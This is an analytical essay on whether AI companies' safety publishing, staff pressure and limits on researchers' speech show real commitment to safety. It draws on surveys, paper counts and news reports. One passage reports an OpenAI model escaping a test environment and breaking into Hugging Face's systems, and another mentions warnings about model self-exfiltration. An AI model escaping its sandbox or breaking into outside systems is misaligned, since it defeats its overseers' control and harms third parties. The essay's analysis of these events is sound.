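Sauermann and Roach, in *The Price of Silence*, asked 1,400 junior life scientists for the lowest salary they would accept in industrial research jobs that differed only in their publishing opportunities. Someone who would take $80,000 with publishing and $90,000 without it values publishing at $10,000. These values varied widely, which an average can hide. A significant share cared little about publishing, and some seemed to see it as a burden.

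Sauermann and Roach (2014), in *Not all scientists pay to be scientists*, used data on more than 1,900 PhD candidates in science and engineering. Almost no amount of money would persuade some of them to give up publishing, but over a third of those most likely to go into industrial research would give it up for no extra pay. Candidates who wanted recognition from their peers or wanted to contribute to society required more pay to give it up, and those who cared more about money required less.

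These answers don't fit easily with Stern's result. If a third of the likely applicants don't mind silence, and fewer than one job in ten requires it, secretive firms should be able to fill their posts without paying extra. One possible explanation is that Stern's sample included people with university offers, who may have cared more about publishing. *A taste for science?* (Roach and Sauermann, 2010) found that PhD students who preferred industry had a weaker taste for science than those who preferred academia. People may also answer questions about hypothetical jobs differently from how they would choose between real ones. Or the secretive firms may have been competing for the best candidates, who tend to value publishing more.

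Sauermann and Roach (2011) disagree with Stern about what those candidates expect to be paid. In *Not All Scientists pay to be Scientists*, the ablest life scientists expected high pay whether or not they could publish, and wanted still more if they couldn't. For people like these, permission to publish is closer to a condition of employment than to a perk, since an employer that allows it still has to pay them well but avoids paying a premium.

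A frontier AI company that wants very able safety researchers is probably at the expensive end of this range. Ability goes with a high price, and so does wanting to contribute to society, which people who choose safety work presumably care about more than most. But Stern's average offer was a little over $60,000, and there is no reason to expect the same percentage among people who earn many times as much.

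Publishing may also be less useful for keeping researchers than for hiring them, partly because it makes them better known to competitors. Sauermann and Roach point out that people who publish to advance science may keep accepting lower pay, whereas those who publish to improve their prospects may later ask for more or leave.

### Telling applicants about good intentions

Permission to publish is a real benefit. An employer may also be able to pay less merely by telling applicants that it is socially responsible. *Social Responsibility Messages and Worker Wage Requirements* (Burbano, 2016) tested this idea in two field experiments.

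In the first, Burbano posed as a company hiring on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for small payments. During a short wait, some workers read about the company's charitable giving and others didn't. All then stated the lowest payment they would accept for a one-minute task, under rules that gave them no reason to exaggerate. Among 434 workers, those who had read the message asked for 14.0 cents on average and the others for 15.8 cents. The difference of about 11% was only marginally significant. The effect was much clearer among workers with perfect approval ratings, who normally asked for about 7 cents more than everyone else but gave up most of that premium after reading the message.

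In the second experiment, a real start-up advertised data-entry jobs on Elance, a site for freelancers. The company told some applicants that it wanted to have a positive effect on the community and the environment and hoped they shared these goals, but this time the message didn't mention donations. Those applicants bid $73 on average, 44% less than the $131 average for the others. There were only 79 applicants, and a few very high bids account for part of the gap. It shrank to about $30 after extreme bids were removed and some applicant characteristics were taken into account. The message also mentioned excellent customer service, so the social goals may not explain the whole difference.

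The Elance message was close to pure cheap talk, yet applicants who read it asked for less money. Burbano asked follow-up questions in the first experiment, and workers who took the charity programme as a sign that the employer would treat them well had asked for less. They may have been thinking about whether they would get paid, rather than about the charities. An AI researcher can learn much more about a prospective employer than these workers could, for example by asking people who already work there. A bare statement of concern about safety should therefore have less effect on AI researchers, but making one costs a company almost nothing.

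### What an indifferent company would do

On this evidence, a company that doesn't care about safety but wants able safety researchers would have to pay more, or settle for weaker candidates, if it stopped them from publishing. If the savings on pay were worth more than what publishing gave away to rivals, the company would allow it even if no outsider noticed.

Recruitment explains publishing only up to the point where the next paper would hurt the company more than it helps with hiring and keeping researchers. A company uncommitted to safety would still want to block a paper that made a product look bad or invited regulation, as long as it expected its researchers to put up with that. Recruitment may not be the main reason a particular AI company allows publication, since a committed company hires from the same pool and would offer much the same terms. But recruitment alone is enough to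 explain ordinary publishing, so ordinary publishing is weak evidence of commitment.

### Staff who can object

Hiring people who care about safety may have consequences the company didn't intend. These employees can object in public, refuse to do certain work, or leave. If they are hard to replace, the company may have to be more careful than its leaders would like. On this view, a large and outspoken safety team should reassure even outsiders who have no faith in the executives.

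The team's existence might be evidence about the executives, because a company that plans to do things its safety researchers will hate has more to lose by hiring them. Suppose that hiring such researchers benefits any AI company by 10 units and that a serious clash with them harms it by 30. A committed company estimates the chance of a clash at 10%, and an uncommitted one at 60%. The expected harm is then 3 for the committed company and 18 for the uncommitted one, so only the committed company hires them. These numbers are invented, and the conclusion depends heavily on how harmful a clash is. If the harm is 12 instead of 30, the expected harms are 1.2 and 7.2, and both companies hire. An uncommitted company that fails to foresee the clash will also hire them.

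In 2025 and 2026 a clash with researchers could be very expensive. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* that competition for staff in 2025 drove pay packages for the most sought-after researchers into the hundreds of millions of dollars. Top researchers also received favourable vesting schedules (the timetables on which employees come to own their shares) and could post fairly freely on X about their own work and their rivals'. An OpenAI investor told Axios, which published Curi's report, that chief executives must prioritise safety and embrace regulation to keep top researchers.

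This power belongs to the people a company needs to build better models, and many safety researchers are not among them. Those researchers benefit from it only if their scarcer colleagues share their worries, as some evidently do. According to Curi, more than 1,000 employees of AI companies backed a petition about "pacing the frontier". When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and criticised its safety practices, several colleagues who stayed endorsed his criticism.

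### A donation and some state bills

Events at OpenAI in 2026 offer a test of whether staff can influence a company. *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC* (Yildirim, 2026) reports that Greg Brockman, the company's president, and his wife had promised $50 million to Leading the Future. This super PAC, a political group that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections, campaigned against candidates who wanted stricter AI regulation or a halt to new data centres. *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026) reports that by the end of September Brockman had told staff there were no plans to give a second $25 million, calling it "so much of a distraction".

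Staff pressure is a good explanation for the retreat. Curi notes that some researchers had openly criticised the group, and Lovely (2026) credits employees with the retreat in *How employees forced OpenAI’s president to back down*, drawing on internal Slack messages. Pho and Waldron (2026) also found, in *OpenAI workers ditched their boss’ politics for Anthropic’s*, that OpenAI employees' own political giving differed from Brockman's and aligned with that of their main competitor.

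The dropped donation is weak evidence of commitment at OpenAI, though. The money was the Brockmans' own, so the company gave up no revenue and the couple kept $25 million. When the news came out, the midterm elections the group wanted to influence were only about five weeks away, and the group had already spent tens of millions of dollars.

Changes in OpenAI's positions on legislation matter more, because a law still binds the company after its employees leave. OpenAI had resisted state regulation, but by October 2026 it had backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last moment, a bill on independent audits in California. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that a top executive also endorsed mandatory outside reviews of AI companies' technology. Researchers and other employees told Axios that they had helped push the company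 toward these positions.

OpenAI gave a different account. A spokesperson told Axios that the company had a lot of internal debate, but that "what ultimately drives our policy positions" was what it saw in its own technology and how quickly that technology was advancing.

The events of that summer support the spokesperson. In July OpenAI acknowledged that one of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In August it asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had previously opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). Citing "recent incidents", OpenAI wanted the law to require monitoring of frontier models during training and evaluation, and stronger cybersecurity throughout development (Сизов, 2026, *OpenAI закликає Каліфорнію посилити законопроект про безпеку штучного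 інтелекту*). These proposals closely match the July break-in, whereas a vaguer request would probably have been enough if OpenAI had only wanted to calm its researchers.

A less flattering explanation is that OpenAI expected regulation anyway and wanted to influence it. Curi's sources close to the companies say executives adapted as political hostility to AI grew, and have concentrated on making the rules as favourable as possible. In its request to California, OpenAI said it now supported "reverse federalism", in which states adopt compatible protections that could later become a national standard. A company that operates everywhere can comply with compatible rules much more cheaply than with fifty different sets. Forlini (2026), in *California's new 'Adam's Law' on chatbots shows OpenAI's strategy shift*, likewise treats OpenAI's negotiations over the law as a new strategy towards the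 states. The law is named for a teenager who died by suicide after consulting ChatGPT.

Researchers may exaggerate their influence, and executives have reason to play it down, since admitting that pressure works would invite more of it. More than one explanation can also be true. An accident gives worried employees a stronger case, and their presence may determine whether the company then asks for tighter rules or lobbies harder against them. Separating these causes properly would require comparing several companies with similar accidents and different staff.

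Based on the reporting so far, staff pressure seems the best explanation for the dropped donation, while the break-in better explains the content and timing of the SB 53 proposals. Either one, or political calculation, could explain the Illinois and California bills. A company may also give up very little by supporting a bill at the last moment if it was going to pass anyway.

Staff influence seems to have hurt OpenAI's standing in Washington. One source close to the Trump administration complained to Axios that researchers had "neutered" OpenAI and that it no longer led on policy, although a White House official called the company an incredible partner.

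### If researchers become easier to replace

If employees changed OpenAI's behaviour, they constrained its leaders, which is different from the leaders being committed to safety. The difference may not matter to someone who wants to know what the company will do next month, but it matters over a longer period, because the constraint lasts only as long as the staff have bargaining power.

Researchers would have less bargaining power if funding for AI shrank, if many more people trained in the field, or if AI models took over much of the research. In the invented example above, this corresponds to the cost of a clash falling from 30 to 12. An uncommitted company can then hire safety-minded researchers for their skills and ignore their objections. But automation could give a few researchers more bargaining power, if people who direct large numbers of AI agents become more valuable.

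A company can also gradually change whom it employs. Over a third of the PhD candidates most likely to enter industrial research told Sauermann and Roach that they would give up publishing without extra pay, so a company can find recruits who don't insist on it. Resignations in protest speed up the change by removing discontented staff. OpenAI's dismissal of three employees for allegedly mishandling sensitive information shows that a company will dismiss some staff even when talent is scarce.

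The effect of a stock market listing is harder to predict. Employees whose wealth is tied up in shares they can't sell have a reason to stay and avoid trouble. Once they can sell, they can afford to resign, which makes a threat to resign more believable. But bad publicity can lower the value of any shares they keep, and the company's leaders now answer to public investors. The company would probably keep publishing papers, since companies also publish to impress investors, but researchers' freedom to criticise or delay a product launch looks more vulnerable.

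Leaders' commitment to safety can also disappear, since leaders retire or change their minds, and boards and shareholders can replace them. But their commitment doesn't depend on what it costs to hire and keep researchers. A concession to safety is therefore better evidence of that commitment if the company could easily have replaced the employees who wanted it, or if no employee had asked for it.

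## What do publication records show, and what do they leave out?

Several people have tried to count the safety papers that AI companies publish. They broadly agree that companies concentrate on a few topics, mostly about how a model behaves before its release. They disagree about which company publishes the most, because they define safety differently and have different rules for crediting papers with authors from several places.

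### Two counts

Delaney and colleagues collected 80 papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. They included a paper if one of the companies had put it on its website or employed its first author, and if it was relevant to building AI systems that are unlikely to cause large-scale accidents or enable large-scale misuse. They assigned each paper to the one category that fit it best.

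| Topic | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | 31 | 39% |
| Mechanistic interpretability | 19 | 24% |
| Robustness | 10 | 13% |
| Safety evaluations | 9 | 11% |
| Power-seeking | 3 | 4% |
| Honesty | 3 | 4% |
| Safety by design (for example, proving that a system will behave in certain ways) | 2 | 3% |
| Unlearning (making a model worse at dangerous tasks) | 2 | 3% |
| Model organisms | 1 | 1% |
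| Multi-agent safety (risks from AI systems interacting) | 0 | 0% |
| Control | 0 | 0% |

Human feedback and interpretability account for 50 of the 80 papers. A zero in a category doesn't necessarily mean that no one worked on the topic. A paper partly about control would have been counted in another category if that suited it better, and a paper whose first author worked at a university or a non-profit was left out unless the company had also posted it. Faulty code also caused the first version of the count to miss some relevant papers, and Delaney and colleagues had to correct it.

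Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) studied a much broader range of research in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*. They gathered 9,439 papers on generative AI, dated January 2020 to March 2025, from five companies (the same three plus Meta and Microsoft) and six American universities. They then used a keyword search followed by a language model to identify 1,178 papers on safety and reliability, 383 of them from the companies. Their definition of safety and reliability covers the whole life of a product, so it includes bias, privacy and effects on users as well as the topics in the table above.

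Strauss and colleagues divided the credit for papers among co-authors and found that about 16% of the companies' generative AI papers concerned safety or reliability, compared with 12% of the universities'. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had more citations for this work than any of the six universities, so other researchers evidently use it.

But the companies wrote little about what happens after people start using a model. Only 67 of their papers (4%) covered areas such as medicine, finance, misinformation, persuasion or copyright, compared with 217 (6%) of the universities' papers. The companies wrote 8 papers on misinformation and the universities wrote 53. Six corporate papers covered behavioural problems such as persuasion and sycophancy (a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear), and none covered addiction or the relationships people form with chatbots. Research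 on ethics and bias now comes mainly from universities.

Strauss and colleagues blame commercial incentives for much of this gap. A company that studies the harm its product is doing may create evidence for a lawsuit, and outsiders can't easily do the study because the company holds the usage data. Strauss and colleagues also blame the influence of people who worry about existential risk and regard the model itself, not the business built around it, as the main danger. If the company is protecting sales, the gap counts against its commitment to safety, but if its leaders sincerely think that loss of control matters more than addictive chatbots, a committed company would leave much the same gap.

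The difference between 4% and 6% is small, and the larger gaps are based on only a handful of papers. Strauss and colleagues found these papers by searching titles and abstracts for particular words, so they would have missed a study of emotional dependence on chatbots that never used words like "addictive" or "persuasive".

### Which company publishes the most?

Two newer counts produced different results. The *AI Safety Index* (2026), for which the non-profit Future of Life Institute asks a panel of experts to grade AI companies, includes a count of research that could plausibly help prevent large-scale harm from misaligned or misused AI. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?*, posted in 2026, covers all 55,794 papers that three leading machine learning conferences accepted from 2019 onwards. A language model classified 2,328 of them as safety papers based on their titles and abstracts.

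| Company | AI Safety Index, 2023 to May 2026 | Three conferences, 2019 to 2026, any author from the company |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 46 | 51 |
| Google DeepMind | 40 | 107 |
| OpenAI | 28 | 74 |

Anthropic ranks first in one column and last in the other. The columns cover different years, but the difference in rank probably has more to do with the kinds of publication counted. A conference count leaves out preprints, reports and blog posts, and Anthropic publishes a good deal of its alignment research on a blog.

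Google DeepMind's researchers appear on 107 of the conference papers but led only 42. Their contribution to the other 65 may have ranged from half the work to one person's advice. Strauss and colleagues divide credit for each paper equally among its authors, so a company with two of the four authors gets half a paper. This is a sensible compromise, but it gives a company very little credit for one senior scientist who designed the study. The best way to count depends on the question. Papers that a company led are better evidence of its own research priorities, while papers it merely joined are better evidence of how freely its staff can work with outsiders.

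Counts of safety papers also depend on how "safety" is defined. The Future of Life Institute leaves out papers on hallucinations (false statements that a model makes up), while Strauss and colleagues list hallucinations among the risks that companies neglect. The same paper could therefore improve a company's record in one count and be left out of the other. *Whose Safety?* (2026) examines 69,290 papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025 to see whether authors who write about harm to people use the vocabulary of safety or of ethics. A company could add to its safety papers by describing more of its work as safety, without changing the research.

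None of these counts measures quality. A forum post introducing Delaney and colleagues' work described counting papers as crude for this reason, but also as the best available method for comparing the value of companies' safety publications.

### Out of how many?

Forty papers might be a lot for a team of 30 but very few for a team of 400. To judge effort, an outsider would want to divide the number of papers by the number of safety researchers, the computing power they used or the company's total research. Companies rarely publish any of these figures in a form that allows comparison.

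*超半数AI初创企业从未发表研究论文* (许, 2026) describes a study by John Ioannidis of Stanford University and colleagues of 317 AI start-ups, each worth over $1 billion. More than half had never led a scientific paper or preprint on any subject. OpenAI received nearly 40% of all the citations, but only eight of its roughly 4,500 employees had led five or more papers. The study didn't count blog posts and technical reports, which many AI companies prefer. Even so, a company's scientific reputation can evidently depend on very few people, and readers can learn little from their papers about what the other few thousand employees are doing.

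One possible way around the problem is to measure safety's share of everything a company publishes. Finke (2026), in *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, used a language model to classify 86 Anthropic posts, 59 OpenAI posts and 233 Google DeepMind papers by their titles. Safety's share had risen at OpenAI, risen slightly at Google DeepMind and fallen clearly at Anthropic, roughly the opposite of what the companies' reputations would suggest. In the comments on the post, one reader pointed out that Finke had missed Anthropic's separate alignment blog. Another objected that frontier companies publish hardly any of their research on making language models more capable, whereas Google DeepMind also does a lot of ordinary science that it can safely release.

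The second objection is more serious, and a hypothetical example shows how badly publication records can mislead. Suppose that out of every 100 projects, Company A does 10 on safety and publishes 8 of them. It keeps nearly all its other work secret, publishing only 4 of the remaining 90 projects. Company B does 30 projects on safety and publishes 24. It also publishes 36 of its other 70, because many of them concern weather or biology.

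| | Safety projects | Published safety papers | Other published papers | Safety's share of publications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company A | 10 of 100 | 8 | 4 | 67% |
| Company B | 30 of 100 | 24 | 36 | 40% |

Company B does three times as much safety research as company A, but company A looks more committed to safety. A company's published record looks safer when it keeps more of its other work secret. Finke did describe the result as an accurate measurement of something whose connection to a company's commitment to safety is doubtful.

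### Findings that stay inside

Some safety research should stay private because publishing it could teach attackers how to get around safeguards. Delaney and colleagues note that a safety technique can also make models more capable, so publishing it may help competitors or foreign governments. Other work goes unpublished for more ordinary reasons, such as researchers not wanting to write a paper. Interpretability research is comparatively harmless to publish, so it probably makes up a larger share of companies' papers than of the work they do.

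These reasons shrink the record but don't necessarily make the company look better, whereas selective release does. Suppose a company runs 20 studies of its own products, of which 10 are reassuring and 10 are worrying, and it publishes all the reassuring ones and 2 of the others. One in six of the published papers is worrying, compared with half of all the studies, even though every paper may be accurate and every author may be honest. A reader who knew the company's rule for choosing what to publish could correct for it, but companies seldom announce such rules, and outsiders learn about them mostly from journalists and former employees.

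The best-known early case is from Google, where Timnit Gebru, who co-led the ethical AI team, left in December 2020 after a dispute over a paper on the risks of large language models. Google had asked for the paper to be withdrawn or its employees' names removed. Gebru said she was fired, but Google said she resigned. Jeff Dean, then head of Google's AI research, said the paper had arrived too late for proper review and ignored relevant work, including research on making models more efficient and less biased. The paper was published at a conference the following March.

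Later that December, Paresh Dave and Jeffrey Dastin reported for Reuters that Google had introduced an extra review for "sensitive topics". Researchers had to consult legal, policy and public relations staff before working on subjects such as facial analysis or sorting people by race, gender or politics. Reuters also reported that Google had asked authors in at least three cases not to cast its technology in a negative light. Google said publicly that its scientists had substantial freedom.

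Taken alone, Dean's objection is one any scientific reviewer might make, and an outsider can't easily tell whether the paper's faults or its conclusions caused the trouble. The Reuters report is more informative because it describes a procedure involving public relations staff, who have no special ability to judge whether a finding is true.

Google DeepMind appears to have tightened its publication rules again by 2025. That April, Melissa Heikkilä and Stephen Morris reported in the *Financial Times* that the company was holding back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months. Former researchers said it was reluctant to release anything that rivals could exploit or that made Google's Gemini models look worse than others. Google DeepMind replied that it remained committed to publishing and that it released hundreds of papers a year. Finke also mentions safety researchers there who reported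 more difficulty getting resources or permission to publish, though this is second-hand.

The publication figures are consistent with that reporting but don't prove it. Strauss and colleagues found a steep fall in Google DeepMind's generative AI papers between 2023 and 2024, and cited Heikkilä and Morris for a possible explanation. But their data also show notable declines at Carnegie Mellon, Berkeley and the University of Washington, which have no chatbot business to protect, so some of the fall may be an artifact of the database. In the Future of Life Institute's tally, Google DeepMind's safety papers went from 13 in 2023 to 11 in 2024 and 9 in 2025, with 7 in the first five months of 2026. These numbers are small enough that one team's output could account for the change in either direction.

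In December 2025, Maxwell Zeff, citing people familiar with the matter, reported in *Wired* that OpenAI had become warier of publishing research on the harm AI might do to the economy, and that this had contributed to at least two people leaving its economic research team. One of them, Tom Cunningham, told colleagues that the team faced a tension between doing rigorous analysis and acting as the company's advocate. OpenAI replied that the team's rigorous work helped the public understand AI's effect on the economy, including where it might cause disruption.

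Most safety researchers don't study job losses, and all these accounts rely heavily on people who were unhappy with their employer. They are still useful because they suggest asking why a company blocks papers. Nearly every company reviews papers before release, and one committed to safety has good reason to, so knowing that a company does this tells a reader almost nothing about its commitment. A committed company might block a paper because it would help a rival, but blocking one because it makes the company's own product look dangerous is much harder to reconcile with that commitment. Readers can't tell when such a paper is missing from the publication record.

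### Publishing for a rating

When ratings count published safety research, a company can publish more to raise its score. The AI Safety Index grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, and one indicator is how much technical safety research a company publishes. The Future of Life Institute says it includes this indicator partly because sharing findings can "signal a commitment to safety that goes beyond proprietary interests".

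The direct reward for publishing research is modest. Panellists grade a whole area at a time and weight the indicators as they like, but if one of them weighted the four indicators under "existential safety" equally, published research would make up a quarter of one of six areas, or about 4% of the overall grade. Raising that indicator from an F to an A would add about 0.17 points on a scale where an A is worth 4. That would be almost enough to raise DeepSeek's 0.47 to xAI's 0.65. For a company near the bottom, publishing a few papers might be the easiest way to improve its grade, and would certainly be easier than giving somebody the power to stop a release.

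There is no evidence that any company has published a paper for this reason, and the panel doesn't seem to reward companies just for publishing more. OpenAI, with 28 papers, and Anthropic, with 46, both received a D+ for existential safety, while Google DeepMind, with 40, scored slightly lower. Reviewers also criticized some popular research, saying that detecting a problem is not the same as preventing it.

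But a rating can weaken the evidence even if it affects only a few companies. In the invented example from earlier, 95% of committed companies and 80% of uncommitted ones let their researchers publish, so seeing a company publish raised an observer's estimate that it was committed from 50% to 54%. If ratings and similar rewards persuade half of the remaining uncommitted companies to allow publication, the 80% becomes 90%, and seeing a company publish raises the estimate only to 51%. If the other 5% of committed companies ignore the rating, silence also becomes weaker evidence against commitment, lowering the estimate to 33% instead of 20%.

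It is still common for a company to have no qualifying papers. The Index lists none from xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai or Mistral. These gaps are probably more informative than the difference between 46 and 28, although they have more than one possible explanation. Z.ai said in its survey response that it has an internal strategy for existential risk that it hasn't made public. The Institute found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI.

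### Cheaper papers

Papers are also taking less effort to produce. In October 2026 the preprint server arXiv limited each submitter to two papers a month, and in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* it described the limit as a stopgap in response to AI. Monthly submissions had roughly doubled in two years, and moderators were seeing more papers with little substance and narrow scope. The limit won't restrain a company much, because fifty researchers submitting two papers a month could still post 1,200 a year.

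Safety papers have increased faster than papers overall. At the three conferences covered by *How much of ML research is about AI safety?*, they rose from 101 in 2023, or 1.5% of accepted papers, to 999 in 2026, or 8.3%, with one of that year's conferences still to come. Much of the increase reflects real interest, and most of it comes from researchers with no link to the established safety organisations. But publishing ten safety papers distinguishes a company less now than it did in 2023.

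Making papers easier to write can make them worse evidence, but that depends on whether AI helps weak writers more than experts, as ChatGPT experiments by Cowgill and colleagues showed. In those experiments, weaker writers gained slightly more on average, though the relationship was only marginally significant.

AI could narrow the gap in output between a serious safety programme and a token one if it helps the token one more. Suppose the serious programme used to produce 20 papers a year and the token one 5. If AI adds 5 papers to the first and 15 to the second, they produce 25 and 20, and an ordinary good or bad year could hide the difference. Something like this seems likely for papers that mostly need competent writing and standard experiments, because the serious team never lacked those skills. It seems less likely for research that needs access to an unreleased model, a lot of computing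 power or a new idea, where a serious team directing hundreds of AI agents might pull further ahead. The number of papers will probably lose its value as evidence sooner than their substance does.

Outsiders can check some of the substance behind a publication record, and it is harder for a company to fake a working tool than to pad a list of papers. Avijit Ghosh of Hugging Face, in comments that 许 reports, argued that releasing enough code, data or model weights for others to verify a result matters more than whether the company publishes in a journal or on a blog.

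### Capacity and topics

A publication record can show that a company had people who could do a certain kind of work at a certain time. A good paper on detecting deception in models is strong evidence that somebody at the company understood the problem, had access to suitable models and got enough time to finish. This is true whatever the company's motive for allowing the paper, and the evidence is strongest when the company's own staff led the work. The evidence goes out of date because researchers leave and take much of the company's ability with them.

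The papers' topics also show what the company has worked on, such as interpretability, which has nineteen papers. They don't show what it has neglected, because an empty row, like the one for control, means only that no paper met the conditions for counting.

Knowing what a company can do doesn't tell an outsider what it will do when a launch date is at stake, but it does make some excuses harder to believe. If a company has published a working method for monitoring its agents and then releases an agent without monitoring it, the company can't easily claim that nobody there knew how to monitor it.

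## How free are safety researchers to say what they think?

Safety papers are mostly about models, so anyone who wants to know what researchers think of their employer has to look at their posts, talks and interviews, or draw conclusions from their silence. Several kinds of rules shape what researchers say, and outsiders can't see all of them.

### What the rules cover

AI researchers generally owe their employer confidentiality, so they can't reveal trade secrets, unreleased models or internal test results. A researcher who writes "our next model failed a safety test last week" has probably broken that duty. A non-disparagement clause goes further and forbids even criticism that reveals nothing secret, so a researcher who has signed one may break it by writing "my employer is being reckless."

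A committed company will insist on confidentiality as firmly as any other, whereas a ban on criticism mainly protects the company's reputation.

Researchers usually need permission to give interviews. In a 2025 forum discussion of *Safety researchers should take a public stance*, by Bagiński and Buteau, Google DeepMind safety researcher Neel Nanda described how this tends to work. He guessed that large companies let employees appear on podcasts or talk to journalists on the record only if they trust them not to say something that leads to a hostile headline. Communications departments often demand the right to edit a podcast before it comes out, and hosts have reason to agree because they want to interview other people from the same company. A researcher who causes trouble doesn't get permission next time.

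Nanda could still say a fair amount about the dangers of AI being real. But a warning that a model might attempt "self-exfiltration" is harder to turn into a headline than a warning that it might escape the data centre. Although specialists understand both, a general audience may not understand "self-exfiltration", so the public probably hears a milder version of what researchers tell each other.

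Companies review blog posts too. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports that around 2022 OpenAI and DeepMind began to clamp down on what staff could publish and post online. A former OpenAI employee described an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff who searched papers and blog posts for unflattering implications. A former researcher there said that the bar was much lower for claims about how good AI would be than for claims about its downsides. These recollections are anonymous, but they suggest that companies release posts selectively, as they do papers.

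In practice, researchers can speak more freely on social media. Nanda thought that giving an unauthorised interview was a much bigger deal than posting something provocative that spreads widely. In spring 2026 Alex Turner, then a research scientist at Google DeepMind, criticised Google's new contract with the Pentagon on X. He began his post, quoted in Fortune (2026), with "I spent the last 2 months trying to prevent this" and wrote that Google had agreed it couldn't veto how the military used its models.

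Companies are hard to compare because most of the evidence is remarks by individuals. In the 2025 discussion, an Anthropic employee who works on making models more capable called the world's approach to AI incredibly reckless and thought a global moratorium lasting decades would be an improvement. This person regularly said such things inside Anthropic with few social consequences, but didn't expect the same at other companies. An OpenAI employee opposed a pause but would happily support banning dangerous superintelligence in advance. Richard Ngo, who had worked at both OpenAI and DeepMind, remembered being more afraid to speak publicly at OpenAI.

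That is only weak evidence that Anthropic was the most relaxed of the three and OpenAI the least, because people who post under their own names on a public forum are those least affected by fear, and Ngo was describing earlier years. The contracts that have become public are firmer evidence.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign an unusually restrictive agreement. According to the passage quoted in Willison (2024), it forbade them to criticise the company for the rest of their lives, or even to acknowledge that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and then broke the agreement, could lose all their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. Piper thought this was likely worth millions of dollars.

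The secrecy made the agreement especially misleading. An outsider who noticed that former employees said little about OpenAI might have concluded that they had few complaints, and the former employees couldn't explain that they had signed an agreement.

According to Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that the provision should never have been in its documents. Critics found the first claim misleading because the fear of losing shares could keep former employees quiet without OpenAI ever taking any.

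Within about a week of Piper's report, OpenAI was releasing most former employees from the clause. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) quotes a message telling them that the company had not cancelled any vested units and would not, whether or not they had signed. OpenAI also told current staff about the change. So the agreement explains some of the silence before May 2024 but little of the silence since, except perhaps among people the release didn't cover.

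### A lifelong ban at Google DeepMind

In the autumn of 2026, a similar clause came to light in Google DeepMind's employment contracts, which people sign when they join.

Sofia Liguori, a research engineer in London, resigned in October and publicly criticised Google even though her contract prohibited it. She was not a safety researcher. Biddle (2026), in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*, reports that her project used AI to make electricity grids more efficient and that she left over Google's military contracts rather than fears of an AI catastrophe. But her contract prohibited criticism on any subject. Liguori told Breese (2026), in *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza*, that she had always been prepared for Google to fire her, but a lawsuit from one of the world's most valuable companies was a different kind of risk.

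Colleagues in Britain then checked their own contracts and found similar wording. Most of what is known about their protest comes from one *Washington Post* report of 3 November, for which the newspaper read one contract and interviewed two current employees. *Google AI Researchers Want Google to Remove Contract Clauses* (International Business Times, 2026) says both employees stayed anonymous for fear of retaliation. *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that dozens of employees joined an internal discussion of the clause and that some compared it to Orwell's *1984*. Nobody has disclosed how many people the clause binds.

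Google made two concessions. An executive told UK staff that the company would not enforce the clause against people who criticised it after leaving, and Google removed the lifelong part from new hires' contracts but not from existing ones. The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks* quotes a spokesperson as saying, "We've always encouraged an open dialogue about safety and responsibility".

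The protesters have good reason to want Google to change the old contracts too. The executive may leave or the policy may change, but the clause lasts for life. The assurance also covers only former staff. Google described the change to new contracts as removing the restriction *after* employment, so current employees, including new ones, may well still be barred from criticising the company.

If Google doesn't intend to enforce the clause against former staff, it should lose almost nothing by giving it up. One of the anonymous employees concluded that the purpose of an unenforceable clause was "to basically intimidate people". Inertia may also explain why the clause remains, since rewriting many individual contracts is tedious and company lawyers rarely volunteer to give up a protection. But OpenAI released most of its former employees by sending them a message, so the tedium can't explain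 much if the clause is still there in a year.

British law limits what such clauses can do. It protects workers who report certain kinds of wrongdoing in the public interest, even after they have left, but the protection has conditions and doesn't cover all public criticism, as Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026) points out. A researcher who reports that the company has broken the law may therefore be protected, but one who thinks it is acting recklessly within the law, a much more common complaint about AI companies, would have to consult a lawyer before saying so.

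### Should researchers speak out anyway?

Bagiński and Buteau argued that many people who join AI companies to make AI safer privately think the race between those companies carries an unacceptable risk of human extinction or loss of control. They wrote that these people should say so publicly and call for a ban on building artificial general intelligence. Nanda disagreed, and the argument that followed is one of the more candid public discussions of what safety researchers leave unsaid.

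Part of Nanda's answer was that the premise didn't apply. Nanda doubted that a ban was politically feasible or that governments would carry it out competently, and didn't think AI was so hard to make safe that every plan using current methods was doomed. Researchers who don't call for a ban may be hiding their views, or they may disagree with those who do.

The other part concerned influence. Nanda expected a public statement either to go unnoticed or to annoy people inside the company. The most prominent scientists in the field had already given warnings, so a few more names would change little. Senior managers might come to see safety researchers in general as radical troublemakers, which Nanda thought had already happened to some extent, and then listen to them less on technical decisions. Speaking up internally would be safer and probably more effective.

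Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that has long warned about superintelligent AI, thought this left the public badly misinformed. Listeners to AI safety podcasts hear cheerful experts discussing technical ideas and may conclude that the scientists have things under control. Soares suggested that a researcher could simply mention in passing, in a friendly tone, that the whole situation was crazy and that stopping would be better, then go back to the research. If a company responded by barring interviews, he thought a worried researcher should consider leaving and publicly saying why.

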